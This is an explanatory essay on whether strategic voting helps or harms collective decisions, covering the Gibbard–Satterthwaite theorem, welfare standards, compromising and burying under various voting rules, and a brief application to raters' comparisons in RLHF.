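# Whether strategic reporting makes collective decisions better or worse

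## What strategic reporting is and why voting rules cannot rule it out

Strategic reporting means misstating one's preferences to get a better outcome from a collective decision. In elections it is usually called strategic or tactical voting. It can also happen wherever else a procedure turns many people's stated preferences into one result, such as when a city assigns children to schools using their parents' ranked lists, or when a company trains an AI model on people's ratings of its answers. Social choice theory studies such procedures. Two researchers proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a false report. Whether false reports lead to worse decisions is much less settled.

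### An ice cream order

*Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) starts with three friends who must order one flavour of ice cream for a party. Alice wants chocolate and Bob wants vanilla. Charlie likes strawberry best, then chocolate, then vanilla. Each friend votes for one flavour, and the flavour with the most votes wins. We assume that a three-way tie goes to vanilla. If Charlie votes for strawberry, every flavour gets one vote and vanilla, his last choice, wins. If he votes for chocolate, it wins by two votes to one and he gets his second choice.

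Charlie's list from best to worst is his preference ranking. A voting rule is a fixed procedure that takes everybody's ballots and returns a winner. It must include a way of breaking ties, since the tie-break can decide the winner, as it does here. A truthful (or sincere) report matches the voter's true preferences as closely as the ballot allows. On a ballot with room for one name, that means the voter's first choice. In a strategic report, or misreport, the voter departs from their true preferences to get a better outcome. Much of the literature uses the word "manipulation" instead. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use it as a purely technical term and grant that strategic voting may not be manipulative in the everyday sense.

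Charlie's vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the winner. A voter acting alone can gain from a misreport only when their vote is pivotal, so Charlie needs a fairly good idea of how the other two will vote. Once he has switched, the three votes (chocolate, vanilla, chocolate) form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own vote. Alice has her favourite. Bob would prefer a different result, but chocolate wins however he votes. The truthful votes were not an equilibrium, because Charlie could gain by changing his.

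### Plurality, Borda and approval

The friends used plurality, where each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, voters rank all the options and each rank earns points. With four options, first place earns three points, second place two, third place one and last place zero. The option with the most points wins. Under approval voting, each person can vote for every option they accept, and the option with the most approvals wins. "Truthful" has a looser meaning under approval voting than under the other rules, since a voter who ranks chocolate second of three can approve it or leave it out without contradicting that ranking.

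*Manipulation and Strategic Voting* (Meir, 2016) gives an example of a misreport under Borda. Two voters rank four candidates b, a, c, d, and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. With truthful ballots, b beats a by 8 points to 7. The third voter then moves b from second place to last, behind two candidates he likes less. Candidate b falls to 6 points while a stays at 7, so a, the third voter's favourite, wins.

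How we judge that result depends partly on how b compared with the other candidates. In pairwise majority votes, b beats a by two to one and beats c and d unanimously. An option that beats every other option in pairwise votes is called the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, and one that loses to every other is the Condorcet loser. An election may have neither, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which one majority prefers a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a. In Meir's example, b is the Condorcet winner, and one voter's misreport makes it lose the election.

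Misreporting can also help elect the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes an electorate in which 34 percent rank x above y above z, 33 percent rank y above z above x, and 33 percent rank z above y above x. If everyone votes truthfully under plurality, x wins with 34 percent, although it is the Condorcet loser because the other 66 percent rank it last. Option y is the Condorcet winner because it beats x by 66 to 34 and z by 67 to 33. If the supporters of z strategically vote for y instead, y wins.

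The same electorate shows that an equilibrium can produce a bad outcome. Suppose there are exactly 100 voters and x wins ties. If one supporter of z votes for y instead, x and y tie at 34 votes each, and x still wins. No single voter can get a better result by switching, so the truthful votes are an equilibrium even though they elect the Condorcet loser. Two voters switching together would be enough to defeat x.

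### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

It is natural to look for a rule under which none of this pays. The term for such a rule is strategyproof: nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the other voters do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved independently that the search has very little room to succeed. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restates their theorem. Take any rule that uses ranked ballots, without any element of chance, to select a single option. Then at least one of the following is true:

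- the rule has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible outcomes always wins;
- no more than two outcomes are possible;
- in some situation, some voter can gain by misreporting.

A deterministic rule with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator is therefore never strategyproof. The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options, an important condition that Conitzer and Walsh state explicitly.

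In the two exceptions, no voter can gain by misreporting. Under a dictatorship, the dictator gets what he wants by telling the truth, and nobody else's ballot counts. Under majority rule with two options, as Meir points out, a voter whose favourite is losing can only make things worse by voting for the other one.

A proof for two voters, Ann and Ben, shows why a third option causes trouble. Suppose a strategyproof rule can elect x, y or z. Ben's menu is the set of outcomes he can still bring about once Ann has filed her ballot. Ben must always get his favourite item on it, since otherwise he would gain by filing a ballot that produces that item. One can show that when both voters put the same option first, it wins, so the menu always includes Ann's favourite. One can also show that the menu depends only on which option Ann ranks first.

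Now let Ann's favourite be x, and suppose the menu contains x and y but lacks z. If Ben ranks z first and y second, y wins. But Ann may rank z above y, in which case she gains by reporting z as her favourite, because z is then at the top of both ballots. This contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof. The menu must therefore contain either Ann's favourite alone or everything, and a similar argument shows that it cannot switch between the two as her favourite changes. Ann is the dictator if the menu always contains her favourite alone, and Ben is the dictator if it always contains everything.

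Changing the form of the ballot does not help much, because Gibbard's 1973 proof also covers ballots other than rankings. In the ice cream case, Charlie's best ballot under approval voting depends on how the others vote. If Alice approves only chocolate and Bob only vanilla, Charlie should approve both strawberry and chocolate. If Alice approves strawberry as well as chocolate, he should leave chocolate off, or he risks a tie between the two.

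Some voting rules are strategyproof when voters' preferences are restricted. Suppose residents vote on where along a street to build a library, and each wants it as close to home as possible. The rule that picks the median of the reported addresses is strategyproof. A resident who lives west of the median can move it only by claiming to live east of it, which moves the library further from their home. But as Conitzer and Walsh observe, nobody can make voters' preferences fit this pattern when they don't. Rejecting every ballot that doesn't fit would force some voters to misreport.

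The remaining way to rule out strategic reporting is to use chance, which Gibbard examined in the 1977 paper. One strategyproof procedure draws a single ballot at random and elects its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on ranked ballots is a lottery over two types of rule: those that only one voter can influence, and those that confine the result to a fixed pair of options. If there are three or more options and the rule must never elect one that every voter ranks below some other option, the only strategyproof rules left choose one voter by lottery and elect that voter's first choice. Gibbard thought all lotteries over these two types "grossly defective" for community decisions. Conitzer and Walsh call some of them "perhaps not entirely unreasonable", but few electorates would accept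 a procedure that ignores all ballots except one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that for every ordinary rule there is at least one combination of preferences in which at least one voter can gain by misreporting. It does not distinguish between a rule with one such combination among billions and a rule that gives voters a reason to misreport in every election.

Researchers have since studied how often a voter can gain by misreporting. Meir describes a result by Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz for the case in which every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Unless a rule agrees almost everywhere with a dictatorship or a two-outcome rule, the chance of a profitable misreport shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of the number of voters and options. The chance can still be small. For plurality with n voters, Meir puts it at about 1/√n, or roughly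 one in a thousand for a million voters. Under most common rules, however, a coalition of roughly √n voters, here about a thousand people, can decide the winner in almost every case. These figures are benchmarks at best, because real preferences do not look like random draws, and Kavner and Xia note that the assumption of equally likely rankings is widely considered implausible.

Voters who could gain by casting a false ballot may not do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a voter needs detailed information about other people's preferences and enough computing power to find the best false ballot, and voters generally lack both.

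The theorem also does not distinguish successful misreports by how they affect other voters. In Meir's Borda example, the third voter gains at the expense of the other two. In the plurality example with x, y and z, the supporters of z gain along with the supporters of y, and only the 34 percent who wanted x lose.

Conitzer and Walsh ask whether it is so bad for plurality voters to desert a third candidate with poor chances, since the winner may simply be the candidate who would have won a runoff with truthful votes. But they also note that voters act on their expectations, so a candidate most voters like can lose because nobody knows how popular she is. The published totals will then understate her support, so voters in the next election won't see the mistake either. Even when the right candidate wins, poorly informed voters cast less effective ballots than well-informed ones, and people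 put effort into guessing and calculating that they could have spent on something else.

Kavner and Xia say that the effect of strategic behaviour on the group's welfare remains unclear. The main dispute about strategic reporting is whether the group ends up worse off because someone can gain by misreporting. Settling it requires a standard for judging outcomes and an account of which false reports people will actually make, neither of which the theorem provides.

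### Training an AI model on people's reports

The problem also arises outside elections. Meir gives an example from machine learning. Several people each label some of the images in a collection as showing a face or not, and a program picks the classifier that best fits all the labels. A person who labels falsely may get a classifier that is closer to their own view but less accurate overall.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training AI chat models, also combines many people's reports into one outcome. People compare two or more of the model's outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which output a person would choose, and gives each output a numerical score. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the AI model more likely to produce high-scoring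 outputs. Everyone who uses the finished model gets the behaviour that the pooled comparisons produced, including people who would have preferred different outputs.

A principal is one of the people whose preferences a shared AI model is meant to serve. The aggregate target is the behaviour that best satisfies the combined true preferences of all principals under a stated standard. The standard must be stated because different standards can favour different behaviour. If 60 percent of principals slightly prefer blunt answers and 40 percent strongly prefer gentle ones, a majority standard favours bluntness, while a standard that adds up strength of preference may favour gentleness. A principal misreports by marking one output as better while preferring another, in the hope of pulling the model toward his or her own wishes. The misreport does harm if it moves the model away from the aggregate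 target. Principals do not always supply the comparisons themselves. Developers often pay raters to follow written instructions, and a rater with no stake in the model's behaviour has little reason to report strategically.

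## Choosing the standard by which an outcome is better or worse

A claim that a misreport made a decision worse relies on a measure and a baseline. The measure is a way of scoring outcomes, such as adding up how much the voters value them. The baseline is the outcome we compare the actual one to, such as the result the same rule would have produced from truthful ballots, or the best result available. Changing either the measure or the baseline can change whether we judge that the misreport made the decision worse.

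### An electorate of 100 voters

Suppose 100 voters elect one of three candidates by plurality:

- 40 voters rank A first, then B, then C;
- 35 voters rank C first, then B, then A;
- 25 voters rank B first, then C, then A.

If everyone votes truthfully, A wins with 40 votes to 35 for C and 25 for B. But 60 voters rank A last, so A would lose a pairwise vote against either rival by 60 to 40. B would also beat C, by 65 to 35. B is therefore the Condorcet winner and A the Condorcet loser.

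Suppose C's supporters vote for B, whom they prefer to A. Voting theorists call this compromising. No voter can change the result alone, but if all 35 switch, B beats A by 60 votes to 40. By the majority standard, their misreporting replaces the worst candidate with the best.

Rankings do not show how much voters like each candidate. Economists express this as utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Suppose a first choice is worth 1 to every voter, a second choice 0.6 and a last choice 0. If A wins, 40 voters get 1 each and everyone else gets 0, for a total of 40. If B wins, 25 voters get 1 each and the other 75 get 0.6 each, for a total of 70. Changing the winner from A to B therefore raises total welfare by 30.

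Now suppose the rankings stay the same, but A's supporters value B at only 0.1 and C's supporters value B at only 0.2. B's victory is worth 4 to A's supporters, 7 to C's supporters and 25 to B's own, or 36 in total. A's victory is still worth 40, so the same false ballots now reduce total welfare.

| Winner | Pairwise votes | Total if every second choice is worth 0.6 | Total if A's and C's supporters care little for B | Utility of the worst-off voter in the two cases |
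|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | loses to B and C | 40 | 40 | 0 and 0 |
| B | beats A and C | 70 | 36 | 0.6 and 0.1 |
| C | beats A, loses to B | 50 | 50 | 0 and 0 |

### Four measures

Researchers compare voting rules by applying such standards to many elections. Condorcet efficiency is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Utilitarian efficiency is how often it elects the option with the largest sum of individual utilities. *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) estimated Condorcet efficiency and a measure of social utility for seven electoral systems.

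Another option is to measure average welfare. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) describes a common version, which divides the winner's total utility by the highest total any candidate could have provided. This measure can change when utilitarian efficiency does not. When A's and C's supporters care little for B, the utilitarian winner is C, with a total of 50. If C's supporters compromise, B wins instead of A. Both outcomes count as failures, so utilitarian efficiency stays the same, but the share of available welfare falls from 80 percent to 72 percent. In the paper's simulations, there was little difference between the results of the two measures.

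A sum can be high even when some voters do badly. Under the Rawlsian standard, named after the philosopher John Rawls, an outcome is better if the worst-off person does better. If A wins, 60 voters get nothing, whereas if B wins, everyone gets at least 0.6, or at least 0.1 if A's and C's supporters care little for B. The misreport therefore improves the outcome by this standard in both cases, even though each of A's 40 supporters drops from 1 to 0.1 in the second.

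Some researchers estimate welfare from rankings alone, using Borda scores in place of utilities. *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (Laiho, 2026), a master's thesis, describes several such studies. In the electorate of 100, B scores 125 points and A scores 80, regardless of how strongly voters feel. This method still makes an assumption about intensity, because it values each step down a voter's ranking equally, so with three candidates a second choice is always worth half as much as a first.

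### Two baselines

The truthful baseline isolates the effect of misreporting, while a comparison with the best possible outcome also includes the faults of the voting rule. Suppose every second choice is worth 0.6 and B's 25 supporters, not C's, are the ones who compromise. They vote for C, who beats A by 60 to 40, and total welfare is 50. Truthful voting would have produced 40, and a victory for B would have produced 70. The misreport therefore raised welfare by 10. It did not cause the remaining shortfall of 20, since truthful voting would have left a shortfall of 30.

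One can use the truthful outcome as a baseline without treating it as the ideal. Laiho describes a 2013 study by Branzei and colleagues that rated each winner by the points the candidate would have received from truthful ballots. A is then worth 40 and B 25, whatever the voters' utilities. The truthful winner always scores highest under this measure, so no misreport can improve the result. Laiho considers it the study's most questionable choice of method.

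A strategyproof rule can also produce outcomes well short of the best possible one. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot scores very poorly on utilitarian efficiency.

### Is misreporting dishonest?

Some people object to misreporting regardless of its results, because it looks like lying. When critics told Borda that voters could manipulate his count, he is said to have replied that he intended it only for honest men. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that much strategic voting is not dishonest. In the 2000 US presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader, who could not win, voted for Al Gore because they preferred him to George W. Bush. The paper compares such voters to people who buy beer because they can't afford champagne.

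They call manipulation sincere when a voter votes for the option he or she is trying to get elected, as C's supporters do when they vote for B. Meir's Borda example is different, because the third voter already ranked his favourite first and gained by lowering a rival. Dowding and van Hees prove that under plurality, any group that can gain by misreporting can do so sincerely. The same holds for every rule with a property they call top-monotonicity, which the Borda count lacks. Under a top-monotonic rule, a winning option still wins if some voters change their rankings in any way that puts it first.

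This answers the charge of dishonesty well, but it does not settle whether misreporting harms the group. If A's and C's supporters care little for B, C's supporters still manipulate sincerely when they vote for B, but total welfare falls.

### Lehtinen's case for strategic voting

Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, defends strategic voting by its results. He defines the best option as the utilitarian winner, which depends on the voters' utilities and not on how they vote. This makes it possible to derive truthful and strategic votes from the same utilities and compare how often each elects that option. In his earlier simulations, strategic voting elected the utilitarian winner more often than truthful voting under every common rule he had studied.

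Lehtinen's explanation is that strategic votes tend to go to candidates with broad support rather than to those with passionate supporters and many enemies. Whether a voter compromises depends on how strongly he or she feels. Lehtinen uses a model by McKelvey and Ordeshook in which voters weigh the difference in utility between two candidates by the chance that their own vote will decide between them. Suppose one of C's supporters values C at 1, B at 0.6 and A at 0. If ties between B and C are ignored, voting for B is worthwhile only if a tie between A and B is at least 1.7 times as likely as a tie between A and C. If the voter values B at 0.2, it must be at least five times as likely, so voters who care little for B need much stronger evidence before they switch.

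This makes harmful compromises less likely but does not prevent them, because C's supporters consider only their own utilities, not the loss to A's supporters.

Lehtinen also rejects the usual way of comparing voting rules without utilities, which is to list the formal conditions they satisfy. One such condition is monotonicity: a candidate should never lose because of gaining support. He borrows an example from Nicolaus Tideman, in which 11 voters use a runoff between the two leading candidates:

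- 3 voters rank A, B, C;
- 4 voters rank B, C, A;
- 3 voters rank C, A, B;
- 1 voter ranks C, B, A.

A is last in the first round, and B then beats C by 7 to 4. Suppose the single voter in the last group comes to prefer B to C. A and C then tie for last place, and if the tie-break favours A, A advances and beats B by 6 to 5. Gaining a supporter has made B lose, so the runoff violates monotonicity. But if that supporter strategically votes for C, B still wins.

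Lehtinen concludes that a rule's formal properties under truthful voting are a poor guide to how it works with strategic voters. He supports this with examples but admits he cannot prove it in general. He also takes it as obvious that intensity of preference matters and that the utilitarian winner is the best option, so his argument will not persuade someone who starts from the majority standard. Whether strategic voting improved outcomes in his own study of the Borda count depends on the standard, since Laiho reports that it raised utilitarian efficiency but lowered Condorcet efficiency.

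### Unequal skill, opacity and lost information

Satterthwaite set out several objections to strategic voting in his 1973 doctoral thesis, and Dowding and van Hees answer each of them. One objection is that people who understand the voting rule and know what others want have an advantage over people who don't. Dowding and van Hees agree, but they blame the unequal knowledge, not the opportunity to vote strategically. They think this opportunity gives citizens a reason to learn how their voting system works and what other people want. Laiho replies that the inequality remains, since people with more time and money find it easier to learn, and cites research by Eggers and Vivyan that found richer and older voters at an advantage.

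Another inequality remains however much voters know. C's supporters can change the winner by voting for their second choice, while A's supporters have no useful response. Dowding and van Hees reply that everyone still has one vote, and that equality does not require people to cast it for their favourite.

Opacity is a problem because the result comes to depend on voters' guesses about each other, which may be wrong. Strategic voting also gives people a reason to hide their preferences. Dowding and van Hees point out that deception can work even in a two-candidate race, where no false ballot can help. Bush supporters could pretend to support Gore, so that Gore's real supporters think he is safe and stay at home. Dowding and van Hees find it harder to answer the objection that results become unpredictable, which they call perhaps the strongest of the five. They reply that uncertainty gives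 voters even more reason to find out what others want. This reply is weak where the information isn't available, as in Conitzer and Walsh's case of a popular candidate whose popularity nobody knows about. Dowding and van Hees accept that manipulation may be very harmful in some cases.

The third objection is that false ballots destroy information about what people want. After C's supporters compromise, the published result is 60 votes for B, 40 for A and none for C, although 35 voters like C best. Green-Armytage and colleagues argue that this makes election results less legitimate and a poorer guide to public opinion. If voters compromise habitually, a third party can hardly challenge the two established ones, even with a better candidate. Elected politicians then face less competition and have less reason to perform well. Measures that evaluate one election at a time don't include this harm.

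Satterthwaite also worried about politicians who vote strategically, because their voting records no longer show what they believe. Dowding and van Hees answer that constituents need to know how their representatives vote, and can judge them on that. Lehtinen replies more generally that truthful plurality ballots contain only first choices, whereas the decision to vote strategically also depends on how strongly people feel. The winner may therefore reflect more information about voters' preferences when they vote strategically. This answers the worry about the quality of the decision, but the published totals still don't show how many people support a given candidate.

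### Can utilities be compared between people?

Adding up utilities assumes that 0.6 for one voter means the same as 0.6 for another. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, thought such comparisons meaningless. Choices can show that a person prefers B to A, but nobody chooses between being one person under B and another person under A. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, took utilities from surveys in which Americans rated presidential candidates on a "feeling thermometer" between 1972 and 1984, but one person's warm rating may still reflect a weaker feeling than another's.

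Lehtinen agrees that researchers cannot get reliable information about how one voter's utilities compare with another's. He argues that they can use such comparisons anyway, provided they apply the same utilities to every voting rule, so that they do not favour any rule in advance. He adds that strategic voting makes true rankings unobservable too, since ballots may not match them, so a theorist who rejects utilities because nobody can observe them should also reject rankings. In his simulations, changing how he compared utilities between voters did not alter the general result. Green-Armytage and colleagues also rely on simulated elections, where they know the utilities because they generated them. They caution that the results depend on the method used to generate voters' preferences.

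These arguments support using utilities to judge how voting rules perform across many possible electorates. They do not show whether strategic voting improved a particular real election. Lehtinen calls assigning utilities to the millions of voters in the 2000 presidential election "preposterously misguided".

Lehtinen argues that, because each person has one vote, no voter's utility should count more than twice as much as another's. Within this limit, in the electorate of 100 with every second choice worth 0.6, B stays ahead of A however much extra weight A's supporters get. Even if their utilities count double, B's total is 94 and A's is 80. They would have to count almost three times as much as everyone else's before A came out ahead. The opposite verdict, that A is better than B, is much easier to overturn. If A's and C's supporters care little for B, giving B's 25 supporters a fifth more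 weight raises B's total to 41, one more than A's.

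## Working out which false reports a rule rewards

Voters can misreport by compromising, which means ranking an option higher than they sincerely would to help it win, or by burying, which means ranking a strong rival below options they like less to hurt its chances. Compromising usually moves support to an option that many people can accept, because other options have little chance of winning. Burying moves support to options that the voter dislikes and that perhaps nobody wants, so a few voters who bury can do more damage than many who compromise.

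### Both strategies in one electorate

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, illustrates both strategies with a single electorate. Candidate A is right of centre, B is left of centre and C is further left. Out of 100 voters:

- 49 rank A first, then B, then C;
- 24 rank B first, then A, then C;
- 24 rank B first, then C, then A;
- 3 rank C first, then B, then A.

B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 51 to 49 and C by 97 to 3. But A wins under plurality, with 49 votes to B's 48. B wins if C's three supporters compromise by voting for B.

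Under the Borda count, B wins if everyone is truthful, with 148 points to 122 for A and 30 for C. A's supporters can prevent this by burying B, which means voting A, C, B. That moves 49 points from B to C, so A wins with 122 points to 99 for B and 79 for C.

The 24 voters who rank B first and A second may retaliate by moving A to last place. If they all do, A falls to 98 points, B stays at 99 and C wins with 103. C is a dark horse, a weak option that wins because many voters used it to bury strong rivals. Only three voters wanted C, and 73 considered it the worst option. Retaliation by fewer voters would not make B win, because C would overtake A before B could.

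A compromise can help or harm the group, but Green-Armytage and colleagues say that successful burying is likely to lower utilitarian efficiency. This makes sense because voters have reason to bury only candidates who pose a threat. Under Borda, these are the candidates many people rank highly, so burying tends to remove a winner with broad support. Strategic voting as a whole can still help under Borda, as it did by the utilitarian measure in Lehtinen's simulations.

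### What each rule rewards

Under plurality, voters name only one candidate, so they can't bury a rival by ranking them lower. But voters often benefit from compromising on a candidate who can win, because a vote for a favorite with no chance does nothing to stop a candidate they like less.

Approval voting rewards milder versions of both strategies. A voter can compromise by approving a second candidate as well as their favourite, and can hurt a rival by withholding approval, without having to support a dark horse. Withholding approval can still backfire. Quinn (2018), in *5 general voting pathologies*, describes 35 voters who rank A, B, C, 25 who rank B, A, C, and 40 who want only C. If everyone in the first two groups approves both A and B, those two tie at 60 approvals to C's 40. Either group can then elect its favourite by approving only that candidate, but if more than 20 voters in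 each group do so, C wins, although 60 of the 100 voters like C least.

The Borda count fully rewards both strategies. A voter has to put a candidate in every place, so moving a rival down always moves another candidate up.

Under instant runoff voting, voters rank the candidates and officials eliminate the one with the fewest first choices. Each ballot for that candidate then goes to the next surviving name on it, and the process repeats until one candidate is left. Ranking a rival insincerely low, or burying, cannot help a voter's favourite. A ballot counts only for its highest surviving candidate, so the order of the names below the favourite makes no difference until the favourite is out.

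Compromising can help voters, though. Quinn gives an example loosely based on Florida in 2000, with 490 voters for Bush, 321 for Nader and 189 for Gore. Gore would beat either rival in a pairwise vote but is eliminated first, and Bush wins. Of Nader's supporters, 310 prefer Gore to Bush. If 67 of them rank Gore first, Nader is eliminated instead and Gore beats Bush by 499 to 495.

Instant runoff also rewards a strategy related to burying, which Green-Armytage calls the push-over strategy. Some of a candidate's supporters rank a weak opponent first so that their candidate faces that opponent in the last round instead of a stronger one.

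Condorcet methods always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, but they differ in what they do when majority preferences form a cycle. Minimax, for example, elects the candidate whose largest pairwise defeat is smallest. Green-Armytage proves that compromising never works under these methods if there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose that winner is A, and some voters prefer B. Their ballots already count for B against A, so moving B higher adds nothing to that comparison, and it doesn't affect A's comparisons with other candidates.

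Burying can work because it can create a cycle, so that the reported rankings no longer show the Condorcet winner. *"Burial" strategy in Condorcet methods*, a page on a site that campaigns for a rival voting system, reproduces an example by Chris Benham. Out of 100 voters, 46 rank A, B, C; 44 rank B, A, C; five rank C, A, B; and five rank C, B, A. A beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 90 to 10. If B's 44 supporters move A to last place, C beats A by 54 to 46, which creates a cycle. Under minimax, B then wins, because B's only defeat, by 51 to 49, is the narrowest of the three.

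Burying a rival requires far more cooperation under minimax than under Borda, where every false ballot takes points from the rival. Minimax elects B only if at least 42 of B's 44 supporters bury A. They also risk electing C, whom 90 of the 100 voters like least, because C beats both rivals if A's supporters respond by burying B.

Green-Armytage estimated how often each strategy can succeed. In one set of simulations, he gave 99 voters and several candidates random positions on four political issues and assumed that voters prefer candidates whose positions are close to their own. The table shows the percentage of elections in which a group of voters could, by voting falsely, elect someone they all preferred to the candidate who would win if everyone voted truthfully.

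| Rule | Compromising, 3 candidates | Compromising, 6 candidates | Burying, 3 candidates | Burying, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 20.2 | 72.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 11.8 | 14.5 | 37.4 | 81.0 |
| Borda | 11.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 59.3 |
| Instant runoff | 1.8 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax (a Condorcet method) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 30.3 |

For approval voting, Green-Armytage assumes that truthful voters approve every candidate they value more than average, and he counts withholding approval as burying. All the percentages are based on the assumption that the whole group cooperates and nobody retaliates. They measure opportunities to misreport, not how often voters take them or how much harm results.

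### Ninety-nine voters and a dark horse

The Borda count deserves a closer look, partly because training an AI model on many people's comparisons can, under some conditions, amount to a Borda count. Take 99 voters in three equal blocs:

- 33 rank A, B, C, D;
- 33 rank B, C, A, D;
- 33 rank C, A, B, D.

If everyone is truthful, A gets 99 points from its own supporters, 33 from B's and 66 from C's, for a total of 198. B and C also get 198, and D gets nothing.

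One of A's supporters can break this tie by voting A, D, B, C. B and C each lose a point, so A wins by 198 to 197. If all 33 of A's supporters do this, A's lead grows to 33 points, with 198 for A, 165 each for B and C, and 66 for D. B's and C's supporters can use the same tactic, so every voter has a reason to bury.

If all 99 voters lift D to second place, D gets two points from each of them, or 198. A gets 99 points from its own supporters, 33 from C's and none from B's, for a total of 132. B and C also get 132 each. D wins, although every voter truly ranks it last.

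Suppose that a share f of each bloc buries. D gets 198f points. Each of the other three loses one point for every burier in the two rival blocs, which leaves 198 − 66f. D wins when 198f is greater than 198 − 66f, which happens when f is greater than three quarters.

| Buriers in each bloc of 33 | Points for A, B and C each | Points for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 0 |
| 11 | 176 | 66 |
| 24 | 150 | 144 |
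| 25 | 148 | 150 |
| 33 | 132 | 198 |

Spreading the buriers unevenly across the blocs does not help D. If all of A's and B's supporters bury, D still needs 12 of C's 33 supporters, which makes 78 buriers instead of 75.

Below the threshold, burying affects only which of A, B and C wins. These three are equally good by any standard that treats voters alike, provided that a first, second or third choice is worth as much to voters in one bloc as in another. The group therefore loses nothing until D overtakes the others and every voter gets their last choice. The threshold is high because D starts with no points. Where one candidate is clearly better than the rest, burying can do harm much sooner, as when A's supporters stopped B from winning in Green-Armytage's example.

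### Whether voters stop in time

One objection is that voters who expect D to win will stop burying. In the 99-voter example, C's supporters would have reason to. If all of A's and B's supporters bury and C's supporters stay truthful, A and B tie with 165 points, while C and D get 132 each. If C's supporters bury as well, D, their last choice, wins. They do better to stay truthful, or to compromise on A, their second choice. Quinn calls the dark horse the closest of his voting problems to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. The 99-voter example differs from a prisoner's dilemma because whether burying helps C's supporters depends on what the others do.

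But C's supporters need to know what the other blocs will do. A poll of true preferences doesn't help, because it shows D with no support and the other three tied. Voters who see that result have a reason to bury but aren't warned of the danger. C's supporters need a poll of how people intend to fill in their ballots, including the lower places, and publishing it may change those intentions.

One of A's supporters can decide whether to bury a rival without exact numbers, by judging whether their ballot is more likely to break a tie between A and the rival or between A and D. Burying looks safe if D seems far behind, but if D seems close, it could elect D, the candidate they like least. The danger is greatest when most voters underestimate how many others are burying.

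*Strategic voting and the borda method*, an article in *Public Choice*, argues that strategic voting is more likely in small groups such as committees, and that the best strategy becomes less clear as the number of voters and candidates grows. But campaign managers can work out the best strategy from opinion polls and tell their supporters how to vote, which makes burying possible in large elections too. A manager could also tell supporters to stop burying, but would need to know what the rival managers were advising.

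Anger may also keep voters from thinking ahead. In a case Quinn imagines, voters who lose to a strategic bloc decide that they have been suckers and must fight back. He thinks habits of cooperation can usually prevent a breakdown, but his own solution is to avoid the Borda count.

### Candidates who enter to change the result

The Borda count is also vulnerable to what Green-Armytage calls strategic entry, in which candidates who cannot win enter a race to help someone else. This weakness does not depend on false ballots. Borda was the most vulnerable to it of the rules he tested.

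Suppose 70 voters prefer A to B and 30 prefer B to A. With only these two candidates, A wins. Now B's party adds two more candidates, whom every voter ranks directly below B. A's supporters rank A first and B second, while B's supporters rank B first and A last. A gets 3 points for each of its 70 first places, or 210. B gets 3 points for each of its 30 first places and 2 for each of its 70 second places, or 230. B wins, although every ballot is truthful and 70 percent of voters prefer A. Under plurality, extra candidates from B's party could only split its vote.

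John Q (2004), in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, argues that Borda would be completely unworkable if anyone could stand. Restricting who may stand reduces this problem but does not stop voters from burying their favourite's rivals, that is, ranking them insincerely low.

Extra candidates also make burying more powerful. If the 99-voter example includes a second weak candidate, E, whom every voter ranks below D, first place is worth four points. A supporter of A who votes A, D, E, B, C then takes two points each from B and C, instead of one. D wins if more than three fifths of each bloc buries this way, down from three quarters.

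### Burying outside theory

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described burying two centuries ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He thought burying gave too great an advantage to "candidates of mediocre merit", and reported that the societies that adopted Borda's method abandoned it after trying it.

A better-documented case comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island state whose parliament used a Borda count to nominate presidential candidates. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, describes the 1991 contest, drawing on a study by Howard Van Trease. Members of parliament chose four nominees from eight candidates, and the public then elected one of the four by plurality. Each member ranked four candidates in order of preference, giving them four, three, two and one points.

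| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke | government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito | opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Bamatang | opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
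| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

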